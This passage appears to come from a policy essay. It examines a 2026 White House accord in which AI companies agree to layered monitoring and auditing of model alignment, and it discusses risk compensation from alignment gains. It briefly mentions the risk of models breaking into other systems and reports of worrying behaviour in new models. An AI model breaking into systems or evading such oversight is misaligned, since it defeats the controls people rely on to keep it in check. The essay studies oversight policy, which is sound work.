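On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about superintelligence.

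Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies agreed to set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
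- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three groups and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results.

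The accord could give American companies, and perhaps their government, better evidence about alignment. It would do little to reassure Beijing, since no Chinese company or official takes part and the auditors' findings can stay private. A favorable audit could therefore encourage an American company to go faster, while China would learn only that the company had sped up.

### No clear case so far

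There is no clear public case of a government accepting more capability risk because of a reported alignment gain. American policy has done the opposite of what risk compensation would predict. The administration removed rules in January 2025, when researchers were finding worrying behaviour in new models, and added a review in June 2026, after results on several alignment tests had improved. Politics and the growing power of AI systems explain these changes better than alignment results do.

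There is little direct evidence of how governments would react to a real alignment breakthrough. Researchers have not yet reported a result that would settle whether people can control superhuman systems, and leaders who sped up a military project because of one would probably keep the decision secret.

The US AI Action Plan hints at how rival governments might reason. It called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, partly because unpredictable ones are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Officials who fund control research for this purpose already intend to use AI more widely if the research succeeds, much as the planners of the New Orleans levees counted on new building in the protected area.
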